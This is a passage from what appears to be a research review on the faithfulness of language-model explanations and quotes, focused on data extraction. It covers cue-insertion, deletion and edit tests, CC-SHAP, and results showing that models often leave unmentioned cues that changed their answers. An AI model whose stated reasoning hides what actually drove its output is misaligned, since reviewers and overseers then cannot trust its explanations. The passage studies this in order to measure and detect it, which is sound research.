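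Some studies compare a model's quotes with passages that evaluators marked as evidence. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a model's cited passages covered 85.0% of the reference evidence on the cases it answered, and 86.4% of the cited text lay inside that evidence. The passages averaged a third of the clinical note, so a random passage of that length would have covered about a third of the evidence. The model therefore found the right part of the note, but a reviewer would still have a lot to read.

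None of this shows that the model used the quoted passage. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) comes closest to testing that, with tasks such as finding which kinds of force a police officer used according to a document. The model cites sentences as evidence for its answer, and the evidence counts as verifiable if the model gives the same answer when shown only those sentences. Roughly half of the evidence was not verifiable. Some of it may have failed only because a sentence was unclear out of context, such as one that refers to the officer only as "he".

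The study also looks for the smallest set of sentences that still produces the answer. One method starts from the full text and removes one sentence at a time, as long as the answer stays the same. If a document states a fact twice, the result depends on which statement the program removes first. The remaining sentence is enough to produce the answer, but the model may have relied on the other one when given the full document.

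Deleting a quote is a poor test for extraction because the value often goes with it. If the model returns "Aarhus" and quotes "in Aarhus", deleting the quote may remove the only mention of the city, so a model that follows the text would have to change its answer. Changing the value inside the quote would be more informative. Suppose a report gives a company's headquarters as Aarhus on pages 2 and 9, and the model quotes page 2. An evaluator could make two copies of the report, changing the city to Odense only on page 2 in one and only on page 9 in the other. If the quotes reflect what the model used, its answer should match the quoted page more often than the other page. The test needs many documents because each altered copy contradicts itself, so either city would be a reasonable answer.

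### Consistency between outputs and the process inside

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these interventions measures faithfulness. The interventions compare a model's outputs before and after a change, so they test whether its answers and explanations are consistent with each other. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because separate internal processes could produce answers and explanations that happen to agree.

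They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and found that the results often conflicted. These are the percentages of 100 e-SNLI examples that passed:

| Intervention | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words that may change the answer | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| Add a cue | 1 | 47 | 100 |
| Add a mistake to the written reasoning | 58 | 26 | 0 |
| Replace the written reasoning with dots | 57 | 38 | 0 |
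| Reword part of the written reasoning | 47 | 59 | 100 |

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, barely reacted to any of the changes to its reasoning or to the cue. This version of the test counts ignoring a cue as a pass but ignoring a mistake in the reasoning as a failure, so the same lack of reaction produced scores of 100 and 0. Neither score is evidence of how good or bad GPT-2's explanations are.

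How researchers count unchanged answers matters for newer models too. If a cue changes a share f of the answers and the model acknowledges it in a share m of those cases, then

pass rate over all cases = 1 − f(1 − m)

In Young's test, cues changed 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers and 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's. Their acknowledgment rates were 39.7% and 68.3%, but by this formula both would pass about 86% of the time. The acknowledgment rates are better for judging explanations because the combined rate also rewards models for resisting cues, which is valuable but a different property.

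To examine more closely how the model processes its input, Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP. They hide different parts of the input to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer, do the same for the explanation, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. Suppose "Tarnwick Lines", "hired" and "chief engineer" contribute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to the answer but 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is 0.18/0.54 = 0.33, while identical contributions would give 1.

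On the three datasets in Parcalabescu and Frank's main results, average CC-SHAP scores lay between −0.21 and 0.35. That suggests a poor match between the input words that influenced the answer and those that influenced the explanation. But an explanation also has to name the entities and form sentences, so it may legitimately draw on different words. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

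Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also defend written reasoning, arguing that an explanation compresses what the model did, so one that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The cue test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful in every setting. For many of these, however, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer, so the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the cue. They also found that part of the cue's influence on the answer passed through reasoning that never mentioned it.

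They also drew many samples per question and measured the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples hardly raised it for cues hidden in metadata or formatting. Even when the chance is near 90%, most explanations can still omit the cue. If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, but someone who reads only one explanation would see no mention of the cue 87% of the time.

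Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but for someone checking a database, an incomplete explanation can be just as harmful as a false one. If a draft label decided the answer and the explanation cites only the sentence's wording, the reviewer has no reason to look at the draft.

The objection that these tests measure only consistency is strongest when a model passes. A failed test still shows that the explanation did not correctly predict the model's behavior, whatever happened inside the model. Madsen and colleagues add that a failure under one prompt does not show that the model can never explain itself. An extraction team can accept both the objection and this caveat, because it mostly needs to know whether the explanations it gets with its own prompt predict what the model will do with slightly different documents.

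### How far the results carry over to extraction

Extraction researchers have mostly tested quotes, while the main interventions come from other tasks:

| Test | Tasks in the studies above |
|---|---|
| Is the quote in the text? | Extraction of species traits, genomics labels, biological links and threat reports |
| Does the quote support the value? | Extraction of species traits, with one rater; medical question answering |
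| Do the cited sentences reproduce the answer? | Document processing close to extraction |
| Does the explanation mention an added cue? | Mainly multiple-choice questions |
| Does removing the cited words change the answer? | Sentiment, multiple-choice questions, entailment |
| Does the explanation mention an edit that changed the answer? | Entailment, common-sense questions |

The general warning that explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer also applies to extraction. Extraction systems use the same kinds of language model, and there is no obvious reason why their explanations should be more faithful when the output is a record. But the measured percentages do not transfer, because they changed with the task, the cue and the judge even within question answering.

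Relation classification should be the easiest task to start with. Like entailment, it has a short text and a fixed list of labels, so the removal and edit tests need almost no adaptation. Entity recognition is harder to test because a model may label Aarhus a location simply from what it learned about the city in training. Removing the surrounding words would then not change the label, and no quote from the text could show that knowledge.

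Full extraction is also harder to test because one edit can change several items at once. If an evaluator removes the word "hired", the model may drop the relation, the event and the job title. The evaluator has to match the items extracted before and after the edit and count those that disappear. Otherwise, the test will cover only the explanations of items that remain.

Adding mistakes to a model's stated reason can show how the model reached its answer only if the reason comes before the answer. In the event-detection prompt that Li and colleagues printed, the reason came after the event type, so the text of the reason could not have influenced the choice of type. An evaluator could still use the cue, removal and edit tests, because they change the input. With a reasoning model, the evaluator could also alter the working notes that come before the record, if the provider allows it.
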